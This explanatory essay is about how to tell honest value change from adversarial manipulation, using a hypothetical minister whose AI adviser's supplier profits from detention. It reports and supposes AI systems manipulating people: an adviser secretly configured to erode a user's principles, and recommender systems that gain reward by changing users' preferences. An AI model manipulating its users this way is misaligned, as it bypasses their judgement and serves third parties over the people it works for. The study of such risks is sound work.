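# Detecting whether a decision-maker's values have been adversarially manipulated

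## What manipulated values are and what a test for them must do

Most people's values change over their lifetime through experience, argument and the company they keep. Sometimes, though, someone who stands to gain changes a person's values by bypassing their judgement. Detecting adversarial value manipulation means distinguishing this from ordinary change. It matters most for people who hold power, such as ministers, judges, military commanders and those who direct capable AI systems, because changing their values also changes how they use that power.

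In a hypothetical case, a justice minister has said for twenty years that the state must never hold people without charge. She starts using an AI adviser to prepare for cabinet meetings, and the subject comes up repeatedly over seven months of evening conversations. By the end, she is drafting a bill for preventive detention and defending it with evident conviction. The company that supplies the adviser also runs detention centres. The adviser may have given her facts and arguments she had never faced, and she changed her mind as a thoughtful person should. Or the company may have set it to wear down her opposition by choosing which cases she saw, flattering her as a realist and exploiting her fear of failing to prevent an attack. She could give parliament exactly the same speech in either case.

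The known cases are much milder. In November 2026, Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech before Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed Welsh Labour, and that the government had not used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026). A journalist asked the AI ethics researcher Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president with an AI assistant was still in control, and she answered in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) that there is no simple way to monitor for good use. She thinks that the more powerful people are, the more they need a network around them that holds their power to account.

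### Values, beliefs and preferences

Values are the lasting principles a person uses to judge what matters. Beliefs are about facts, and everyday preferences come and go. The minister's old position rested on a value, roughly that liberty matters more than a modest gain in safety. If she learned that attacks had tripled, she might back the bill while keeping that value, since only her estimate of how much safety was at stake would be different. If she now thinks a suspect's liberty counts for little, her value has changed. She votes the same way in both cases, and she may not be able to tell which happened.

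Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, similarly object that the draft law they studied prohibited AI systems from distorting people's behaviour but not their preferences. They would add preferences, defined broadly enough to include values, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking for something. They argue that a system can distort what someone wants today and do its harm through a choice the person makes much later, with no bad behaviour in between for a regulator to notice.

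Most of the experimental evidence concerns beliefs rather than values. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written for governments, describes several studies. In one, with 76,977 people, AI systems moved stated agreement on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. In another, short conversations cut belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. In a third, the views of people who wrote with the help of one-sided AI suggestions shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% of them noticed the bias. There is still little evidence from outside the laboratory, and none of these results shows that a principle someone has held for twenty years changes as easily.

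### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Manipulation can be defined as deliberate influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons to weigh, as rational persuasion does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain that a rational persuader succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny, while a manipulator circumvents or weakens that person's ability to scrutinise it. Coercion differs from manipulation because it removes a person's options without interfering with their judgement.

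Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. The philosophical accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; current version March 2026) help explain why. Many writers take manipulation to be hidden influence. That fits the company that secretly steers its adviser, but it fits poorly with nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard for the target to miss. Others treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, a groundless suspicion or an inflated fear. Iago does all of this to Othello. But nagging need not involve a trick either, so some writers also count pressure short of coercion as manipulation. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers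 most of the examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

Manipulators don't always bypass reasoning, either. A candidate who uses biblical phrases in his speeches so that devout voters will think he shares their faith relies on them to draw that inference. Emotional influence is also hard to classify. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a work on AI systems, treats emotional framing as a way past deliberate scrutiny and gives it as an example of influence through cues other than the merits of an argument. But a graphic picture of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new and work entirely on feeling, and few people would call it manipulative.

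What evidence a test must gather depends on how these disputes are resolved. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) holds that someone who knows of the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows of it and does not assent is being coerced. On that view, the tester must find out what the minister understood about her adviser. Asking her is a poor method because, as the paper points out, asking people whether a system changed them can itself prompt them to say yes. On the trickery view, the tester must examine the reasons she was given, but philosophers disagree about the sense in which those reasons must be bad. Some say the manipulator must consider them bad, in which case the evidence is inside the company. Others say they must in fact be bad, in which case a careful reader might find the evidence in the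 transcripts.

It is harder to say whether manipulation is "deliberate" when an AI does it. Carroll and colleagues separate a system's incentive to change people from its intent to do so. A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so is one of the ways its actions increase its reward in training. A recommendation system that gets more reward from predictable users has an incentive to make users predictable, even if no engineer wanted that. The researchers say a system has intent only if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. They find no agreed way to measure intent.

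Detecting manipulative tactics is also a different task from detecting a changed mind. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants talked with a Google model instructed to push one side using manipulative tactics, others talked with the same model instructed to push one side without deceiving anyone, and a control group read one-sided information cards. In the policy conversations, an automated judge found manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative instructions and 8.8% under the non-deceptive ones. Both versions changed people's minds more than the cards did on most measures, with no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, and maligning outsiders with more.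 In finance and health, the manipulative instructions did increase the effect on some measures, so tactics can matter. But finding manipulative tactics in the minister's transcripts would not establish what changed her mind, and finding few would not clear the company.

### Wei Dai's two problems

An early statement of the worry in AI safety came in 2018 from Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on the subject. He started from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. One is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a human to notice, so that the system misreads them. The other is distributional shift, in which a system meets inputs unlike those it trained on and performs much worse. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. They may produce sensible judgments only in a small, poorly understood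 range of situations, and nearly random ones outside it.

Even AIs that sincerely try to help could push people out of that range by accident. They might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist. An AI that searches for whatever its user would most approve of is, in effect, also searching for things the user would approve of by mistake. It might find, for example, a moral argument that is wrong but extremely convincing.

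Dai's other problem was deliberate corruption, and he thought the attacker had the advantage. The attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target accepts the new values or acts more usefully to the attacker, and AI systems learn well from objectives that are easy to measure. The defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also end the person's moral growth. Dai added that blocking outside messages is a reasonable defense only for people with simple, settled values, since people who are unsure are still learning.

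One of several researchers who replied thought the analogy weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and have some sense of the limits of their knowledge, the researcher argued, which should alert them to a strange input even when their gut judgement is badly wrong. Explicit reasoning has also worked in conditions far from those in which humans evolved, whereas machine-learning systems fail on examples very close to their training data. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But he argued that both can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or one can be confident enough to override the other. He cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where human manipulators had already got past this safeguard, and doubted that it would hold against a much stronger optimizer.

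Another researcher accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values, but asked what the comparison with machine learning added, since the available remedies look very different. Dai replied that he had come to see human error as much more common than he once thought, with good judgement limited to a narrow range of conditions. Neither side had data, and the main open question is still how wide that range is.

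Two further objections bear on testing. One participant asked how a person's values can be mistaken when they are themselves the standard. Dai had no formal reply and could say only that some values seem less arbitrary than others, such as those learned in familiar situations compared with those a cosmic ray might cause by striking the brain. A tester therefore needs some standard other than the person's present values, and philosophers have proposed several accounts of which changes count as legitimate. The other objection was that if people cannot recognise the inputs that corrupt them, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, they are already immune. But recognition is not all or nothing. The minister may be unable to see what is happening to her in month five but able to see it a year later, or a colleague who never used the adviser may see it for her.

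### What goes into a test and what comes out

Any test for manipulated values starts with a person whose values appear to have changed. The tester collects evidence, which may include the person's present statements and choices, a baseline (a record or estimate of their values to compare these with), and information about who influenced them and how. The tester then judges how suspicious the change is, flags it as manipulation if the suspicion exceeds some threshold, and otherwise treats it as honest.

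The tester is correct when they flag a manipulated change or pass an honest one. Flagging an honest change is a false alarm, and passing a manipulated one is a miss. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces misses but increases false alarms. A miss leaves the minister using their power to serve the company, while a false alarm discredits a politician who honestly changed their mind.

How far to trust a flag depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of manipulated people whom the test flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest changers whom it flags. The base rate is the share of manipulated people among everyone tested. Together they give the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are victims of manipulation:

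positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

Suppose that 1,000 officials have changed their position on an important issue and that 20 of them were manipulated, a base rate of 2%. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Manipulated (20) | Honest (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 (false alarms) |
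| Passed | 2 (misses) | 882 |

The test flags 116 people, of whom 18 are victims of manipulation, so its positive predictive value is about 16%. Roughly five in six flags fall on people who haven't been manipulated, even though the test classifies nine in ten people correctly. With a base rate of 20%, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 69%. With a base rate of 2%, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the value to about 65%. For rare outcomes such as violent radicalization, the base rate is far below 2%.

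The arithmetic also assumes that somebody knows which 20 were manipulated. Experimenters know because they did the manipulating. Outside the laboratory, a tester has to find this out some other way before measuring sensitivity, and the disputes over definition arise again.

The proposed tests use different evidence. A value-consistency check compares what a person now says or chooses with their earlier commitments. A cooling-off period delays a decision, or keeps it reversible for a time, so that pressure can fade. A test of reflective endorsement checks whether the person still approves of their new values after calm and informed thought. Provenance tracing works back from the change to the sources, conversations and events that produced it. A counterfactual comparison compares the person's present values with an estimate of what they would have valued without the influence. In third-party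 review, someone outside the relationship makes the judgement. Banks already attempt something similar with customers who may be acting under a scammer's influence, as do researchers who study the language of people who may be radicalizing.

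## Why honest changes of mind and manipulation look alike

Asking whether a decent, well-informed person could hold the justice minister's new view of detention would tell us very little about whether she was manipulated. Many people have come to support preventive detention after honest thought, and a skilled manipulator could also have talked a supporter out of it. A test based only on the content of someone's values will flag people who reasoned their way to an unpopular position and miss people who were manipulated into a respectable one. Akbulut and colleagues therefore define manipulation by how the influence works, regardless of which view the target ends up with.

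Content still counts as evidence. The minister's new view is worth money to the company that supplies her adviser, which is a good reason to look more closely, but most policies benefit somebody. Content plays a larger role in substantive accounts of autonomy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists alongside content-neutral ones. On a substantive account, some values, such as a wish to be someone's slave, are incompatible with governing oneself, however the person acquired them. Even if such an account is right, it would identify only extreme cases, and support for preventive detention isn't one of them.

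Attempts to measure manipulation in AI conversations face the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, uses a classifier to find value judgments that the AI has shifted in ways the user does not endorse or that conflict with the user's "authentic values". Under its instructions, some shifts count as appropriate because people refine their values through dialogue, so whoever applies them must already have some idea which values are authentic. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency, deducts three points from an assistant that uses subtle tactics to steer a user away from a stated value. One of its examples is offering unsolicited counterarguments, which an honest friend also does.

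### Three people who come to love jazz

If the content of a change in values does not separate honest change from manipulation, perhaps the process does. In *1. Premise one*, part of an essay series on AI and human values, Ammann (2023) argues that values can change in several ways. A person can replace a value, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally. They can add one, such as compassion, while keeping the rest. Or they can refine one, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to think it also rules out misleading people with true ones. None of these changes is suspicious in itself. The minister may have dropped her principle about liberty, or she may have refined it to include the liberty of people who live in fear of attack.

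Ammann then describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through parts of a concert with a friend, but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and slowly comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love jazz too. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows him one video after another about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, reading books about jazz and going to concerts.

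All three now value jazz, which is harmless, yet most people would say that something went wrong in Elsa's case. Ammann describes the difference as one of legitimacy, a term borrowed from political philosophy, where it applies to the procedures of institutions. A change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person determined it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose. Ammann thinks Finley's case has elements of both legitimate and illegitimate change. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no earlier sense that jazz was worth exploring, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann offers the account as a starting point for a theory.

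In the minister's case, the proposal at least leads to questions that someone could investigate. Did she bring up detention, or did the adviser keep returning to it? If she had asked for the best case against her new view, would she have got it?

One reader of the essay objected that people absorb the values of almost any social group they join. They pretend to hold the values at first, but because other people see through the pretense, they end up holding them sincerely. Hardly anyone plans this, and it is usually fine, so a strict demand for self-determination would condemn much of ordinary life. The same reader found problems with three other rules. A rule against chemical interference with the brain would count against antidepressants, since they can alter what a person cares about. A rule that accepts any change from a drug taken voluntarily would cover a patient who agrees to take one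 without knowing that it will cause schizophrenia. The last rule, that the person must approve the change in advance, runs into a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one percent more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes him slightly more willing to take the next, so he approves every step toward becoming someone he would have abhorred.

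Another reader thought that some changes are acceptable even though nobody can stop them halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge where pausing is dangerous. The reader suggested that losing control may not matter if the person approves now and a wiser, better-informed version of them would too. Ammann replied that there may be no single wiser version, and that nobody knows what it would accept. She granted that her criterion rules out some good changes, but thought that abandoning it would risk much worse. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* counts preventing legitimate change as a failure, as well as causing illegitimate change.

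### Two people with the same mind

Philosophers have long argued over a closely related question in their work on autonomy, or self-government. Nearly all of them think that brainwashing undermines autonomy, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), they disagree about why.

On some accounts, autonomy depends only on how a person's current attitudes fit together. Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from desires about desires. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. On Frankfurt's early view, people govern themselves when the desires that move them are the ones they want to be moved by, regardless of how they acquired either. A strict version of this view implies that even an addict who cannot resist a drug is autonomous, provided they have no objection to being addicted. The minister would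 easily qualify as autonomous, because she wants the bill and is glad to be the sort of politician who wants it.

The best-known objection uses a case of psychological twins that Alfred Mele described in 1995. Two people have exactly similar beliefs, desires and abilities, but one developed hers in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, argues that since the twins need not differ internally, only their histories can explain why one is autonomous and the other is not. Frankfurt was willing to say that the twins do not differ, at least in their responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as holding that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits the rest of their mind, "it makes no difference" how they came to have it.

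Mele's preferred counterexample is an exceptionally kind woman who has worked hard to become kind. While she sleeps, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Mele expects readers to feel that she is not responsible for what she does. But he also describes Phil, a generous man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief while he sleeps. The next day he volunteers on a building site as usual, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele admits that it would be hard to persuade most readers to deny him that credit. Phil's change is smaller than the kind woman's, which may explain the difference. People may also mind a hidden process much less when they like the result. If so, their sense that a minister "isn't herself" could partly reflect what they think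 of her bill.

Questioning might not expose the brainwashed twin. David Shoemaker, defending an account based on present attitudes, suggested that victims of mind control cannot reflect critically on their implanted values. Weimer answers that a manipulator need not remove that ability. The manipulator only has to make the new values central to the victim's identity, so that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom questions them. Most people treat their deepest values this way. If an examiner asked the minister to think critically about detention, she might well do so with great skill, starting from the premise that the state's first duty is to prevent attacks.

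Finding that an examiner cannot argue the minister out of her bill does not help much either, because she could be a victim of manipulation or a woman of principle. On the account that Weimer attributes to Mele, a person is compelled to hold a value if it bypassed their control over their own mind and they are now practically unable to shed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explain that Frankfurt, by contrast, took the experience of being unable to will otherwise as the best indication of where a person stands. Philosophers often cite the example of Martin Luther, who said that he could not do otherwise than protest.

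Other philosophers ask whether a person's motives respond to reasons. An examiner could test this by, for example, presenting evidence that detention has failed elsewhere and seeing whether the decision-maker wavers. But people can hold honest convictions stubbornly, and a manipulated person can be quite responsive to the evidence that their new values make relevant.

John Christman tried to let people judge how their own desires developed. In his original theory, a desire was autonomous if the person approved of how it developed, or would have approved, and that approval did not result from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. In his later theory, a desire is autonomous if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on it and its origins. This suggests a practical test of showing the minister everything the company did and asking whether she still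 stands by her view. Weimer objects that her answer would depend on the mind she has now. A thorough manipulator would have changed that mind so that she was grateful for the influence.

Acquiring a desire freely is not enough, either. Mele's character Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict for research. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous but finds she cannot stop. She acquired the desire freely but no longer controls whether she keeps it. Similarly, the minister's free choice of adviser would not rule out manipulation afterwards.

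If Frankfurt is right, a tester who sees only the present person could establish through a good interview whether the minister's values are her own. The interview still could not establish whether the company steered her, which parliament would want to know even if she bears full responsibility for the bill. If the historical accounts are right, an interview alone cannot establish whether her values are her own, and the tester also needs transcripts, dates and the company's instructions to the adviser.

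Mele requires only that a person's past be free of certain kinds of manipulation. He does not also require a history of developing values in the right way, partly because he cannot rule out the possibility of someone like Athena, an imaginary woman who comes into existence with a full set of values and the ability to shed any of them. A tester who followed Mele would not treat gaps in the record of how somebody changed their mind as evidence against them.

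### Why the earlier self can be a poor judge

A person's earlier self may be a poor judge of whether their values changed honestly, even though it predates the influence. The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why in her work on transformative experience. Becoming a parent, immersing oneself in an unfamiliar culture or nearly dying can change what people value in ways they could not have imagined beforehand. Someone without children cannot fully work out what parenthood will be worth to them, because the experience will alter the standards they would use to assess it. Giving up sleep, money and a promising career may look irrational to them before the birth and reasonable a year later.

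The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally guide themselves into values they do not yet have, which she calls aspiration. As Ammann explains, an aspirant acts on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel sits through concerts because he suspects there is something good in jazz that he can't yet hear, and he wants to want it. If someone asks him halfway through why he keeps going, his reasons will sound weak, and so might those of a person under manipulation.

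Callard's account suggests looking for an inkling that came before the influence. If the minister had confided doubts about her old position to a colleague before she used the adviser, her change would look more like Daniel's. But people can discover such doubts in hindsight, and a clever manipulator searches for real ones to exploit.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the conflict between earlier and later selves mathematically. Computer scientists often model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In a *Dynamic Reward* Markov Decision Process, the scoring can change too. It has five parts, written M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

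- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how they judge events, so it covers beliefs and emotions as well as values.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the AI takes action a.
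- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, when in cognitive state θ, gives to that action and its result in the world.

The AI's actions can change the person who scores those actions. A person in one cognitive state can also score what happens to them in another state.

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy videos, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. His scores for one step are as follows.

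| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants no conspiracy videos, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants them, even if he recovers. No policy is best by both sets of scores, which the researchers call normative ambiguity.

Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. The total depends on which Bob does the scoring.

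| Who scores | Do nothing three times | Show videos three times |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob | +30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Final Bob | +30 | +300 |

Only initial Bob objects to the videos. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will accept one bad step to get good ones afterwards, so it will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective. Using final Bob's scores is even worse, because converting him is then worthwhile even in a single step. Asking the minister today whether she is happy with how her views have changed is equivalent to using final Bob's scores.

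Deferring to the initial self protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by his initial scores is to show him videos forever, and to convert him again if he recovers. The researchers call this lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not fix this, because once influenced he will repeat his request. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. A tester who compares the minister with her earlier record also defers to her initial self. The tester has the same problem if someone had already manipulated her when she made that record, or if she had never thought the matter through.

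An assistant that serves a person's initial self may not even preserve that self. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man most wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment, each of which uses a different rule for whose scores the AI should maximise.

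| Notion | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | It can pay to change the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Successful manipulation earns approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, or later misery |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help them do better than that, and can still do harm |
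| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self picked as correct | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Those of every possible self, none of which may fare worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

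They found that every notion either risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, since inaction always passes. They would let an AI influence people within limits. For example, it should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values, and the person should endorse the outcome in retrospect. But they measure endorsement from the person's final state, so a contented conspiracy theorist with no inner conflict could satisfy both conditions. Only their other requirements, such as that the person's beliefs stay grounded in evidence, could rule him out.

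The most important result for detection comes from comparing Bob with Diana, whose case has a different story but is mathematically identical. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone, which she scores at +10, or nudge her to work out, which she scores at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it. Someone might reasonably side with Bob's earlier self and Diana's later one, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

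One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, such as that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. They also concede that Diana may have every right to stay on the couch. The scores are invented, so they don't show how often real cases match this closely. But one such pair is enough to prove that a complete record of what a person wanted, before and after, can fit either corruption or growth.

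### The outward signs

Friends and colleagues rarely have such a record. They notice that someone changed quickly, got their new ideas from a single source, made new friends, became fervent about the cause or broke old ties.

Speed is perhaps the most striking of these signs. Kanwal and Tran mention YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, but nearly dying can change a person's priorities in an afternoon. Dependence on a single source looks worrying in Elsa's cult and fairly worrying in Finley's stream of videos, yet a reader may give up meat because of one well-argued book. People make new friends when they join a cult, but also when they emigrate or have a first child. Fervour is ambiguous too, since a new vegetarian who lectures the family over dinner may have thought about the question more carefully than the rest of them.

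Broken ties, which look like the strongest sign of manipulation, can also follow an honest change of mind. Cults often isolate their recruits, but a member who realizes they were misled and leaves may also lose every friend they have.

The signs could still be useful if they were much more common among manipulated people. Suppose that fervour accompanies 60% of manipulated changes and 20% of honest ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 officials, 20 of whom were manipulated, flagging everyone who showed fervour would pick out 12 victims and 196 honest people, a positive predictive value of about 6%. Requiring several signs at once may help less than expected, because the signs also occur together for innocent reasons. For example, someone who moves abroad makes new friends and loses touch with old ones in the same year.

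The minister might not stand out. Her views changed over seven months, and she need not have lost any friends over it. She speaks for the bill with conviction, as ministers usually do for their bills. She did work through much of her thinking with one adviser, but ministers relied on trusted advisers long before AI advisers existed.

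## Comparing present values with earlier commitments

The justice minister's speeches against detention without charge span twenty years, so a tester could start by comparing them with what she says now. A careful value-consistency check has five steps.

1. While the decision-maker appears free of the influence in question, she writes down what she values, how strongly she values it and what would change her mind.
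2. Months or years later, she answers the same questions again.
3. A tester measures the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. The tester compares this distance with how much people's answers vary when nobody is manipulating them.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, the tester takes some further step, such as reading her conversations with the adviser.

Old speeches make a weak baseline, because politicians also speak for their party and to their audience. A private record that includes reasons is more useful. The minister's bill would fit her baseline if she had written that she would accept detention only if attacks tripled, and they then tripled, but not if she had written that no number of attacks could justify detention. The further step should be mild, since automatically holding her to her old position would produce the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues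 describe.

### How much values vary without manipulation

Psychologists often measure values with Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts them into ten types, such as security, benevolence, self-direction and power. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch adults on nine of these types seven times between 2008 and 2020. They first checked whether the people who cared most about a value, such as security, still cared most about it in later surveys. A correlation of 1 would mean that people stayed in the same order, and 0 that the earlier order did not predict the later one. The average correlation was .53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and .44 over the full 12 years.

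The study also compared each Dutch participant's own rankings of the nine values in 2008 and 2020, which is closer to what a tester needs. The median correlation between the two rankings was .70, but for a quarter of participants it was below .47, and a few had almost reversed their ranking. Presumably, correlations this low can occur without manipulation.

Much of this variation is probably noise in the questionnaire. The average correlation was .53 after one year and .44 after twelve. If nobody's values changed in the first year, measurement error explains all of the initial drop, and dividing .44 by .53 gives a true 12-year stability of about .83. Some people's values surely did change that year, so this is only a rough estimate. Consistency also depends on how people are asked. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* compares ways of measuring life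 values over intervals of minutes, too short for the values to change much. People were more consistent when they picked the most and least important value from small sets than when they ranked a list.

Stability also depends on a person's age and on how important the value is to them. In the German surveys behind *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, the correlations for most broad groups of values rose from around .5 when participants were in their twenties to between .64 and .72 by their late forties. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that the more important a value was to someone, the more stable it tended to be. A middle-aged minister who drops one of her most important principles is therefore more unusual than the averages imply.

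Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when they need to know whether a patient has really improved or has just filled in a form differently. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out a formula for it:

reliable change = (later score − earlier score) ÷ (s × √(2 × (1 − r)))

Here s is the standard deviation of scores across the population, and r is the correlation between two measurements of people who have not changed. Noise alone puts the result outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. With the Dutch figure of .53 for r, a score has to move by 1.9 standard deviations to leave that range, which is roughly the distance between the 83rd and 17th percentiles in how much people care about liberty. With a much better questionnaire and an r of .90, a move of 0.9 standard deviations would be enough.

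A tester who checks nine values also has nine chances of a false alarm. If the nine varied independently, 37% of people whose values had not changed would cross the threshold on at least one.

### The same moral question on different days

A minister decides particular cases, and judgements about such cases can change within days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like the years of life they stood to gain and how many dependants they had. The researchers repeated six of the pairs in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks, and shuffled the layout to make the pairs harder to recognise.

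In the larger of two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse about which of two patients should get a kidney. Only five of them chose the same patient every time in all six pairs. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided opinion, they chose the other patient 12% to 14% of the time.

A tester who asks only twice would see more mismatches than that, because either answer might be the unusual one. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads suggests that two randomly chosen answers to a divisive pair would differ about a fifth of the time. This is in line with earlier research that Boerstler and colleagues cite, in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

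Haste does not seem to explain why people sometimes broke with their usual choice, since they took longer over those answers. They also switched more often when their other answers implied that they saw the two patients as nearly equal. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. Some of that disagreement came from having few answers per session, but models of an imaginary decider who always followed a fixed rule agreed on 89%.

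Detention without charge divides opinion, and a politician who had always found it a close call might well answer differently on a different day, but the minister had never seen it that way. When making the baseline, a tester could ask her the same questions on several days to measure how much her answers ordinarily vary. The tester could then compare later changes in her answers with her own variation instead of the Dutch public's.

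### Why memory cannot supply the baseline

Asking the minister what she used to think would be much easier, but her answer may be inaccurate because people who have changed their minds tend to remember their old view as being like their new one. *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena* (Bem and McConnell, 1970) reports an early demonstration in which students wrote essays against their own position. Their attitudes moved toward the position they had argued, and their recollections of their earlier attitudes closely matched their new ones. Critics replied that the order of the questions could have produced the match, since someone who has just stated an opinion may feel pressure to give a consistent answer about the past.

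Later experiments found the same pattern. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, describe a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman in which high-school students discussed bussing pupils to achieve racial integration. In each group, a confederate of the researchers argued well for the opposite side. The students moved toward the confederate's position, and the original attitudes they then recalled were closer to their new ones than to what they had written before the discussion.

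Wolfe and Williams asked students early in the semester whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Six to eleven weeks later, the students read a one-sided article, stated their present belief and tried to recall their earlier answer. The averages below are for students whose article contradicted their original view, on a nine-point scale where 1 is the most extreme version of that view.

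| | Original belief | Belief after reading | Recalled original belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (128 students in all) | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Second experiment (117 students in all) | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

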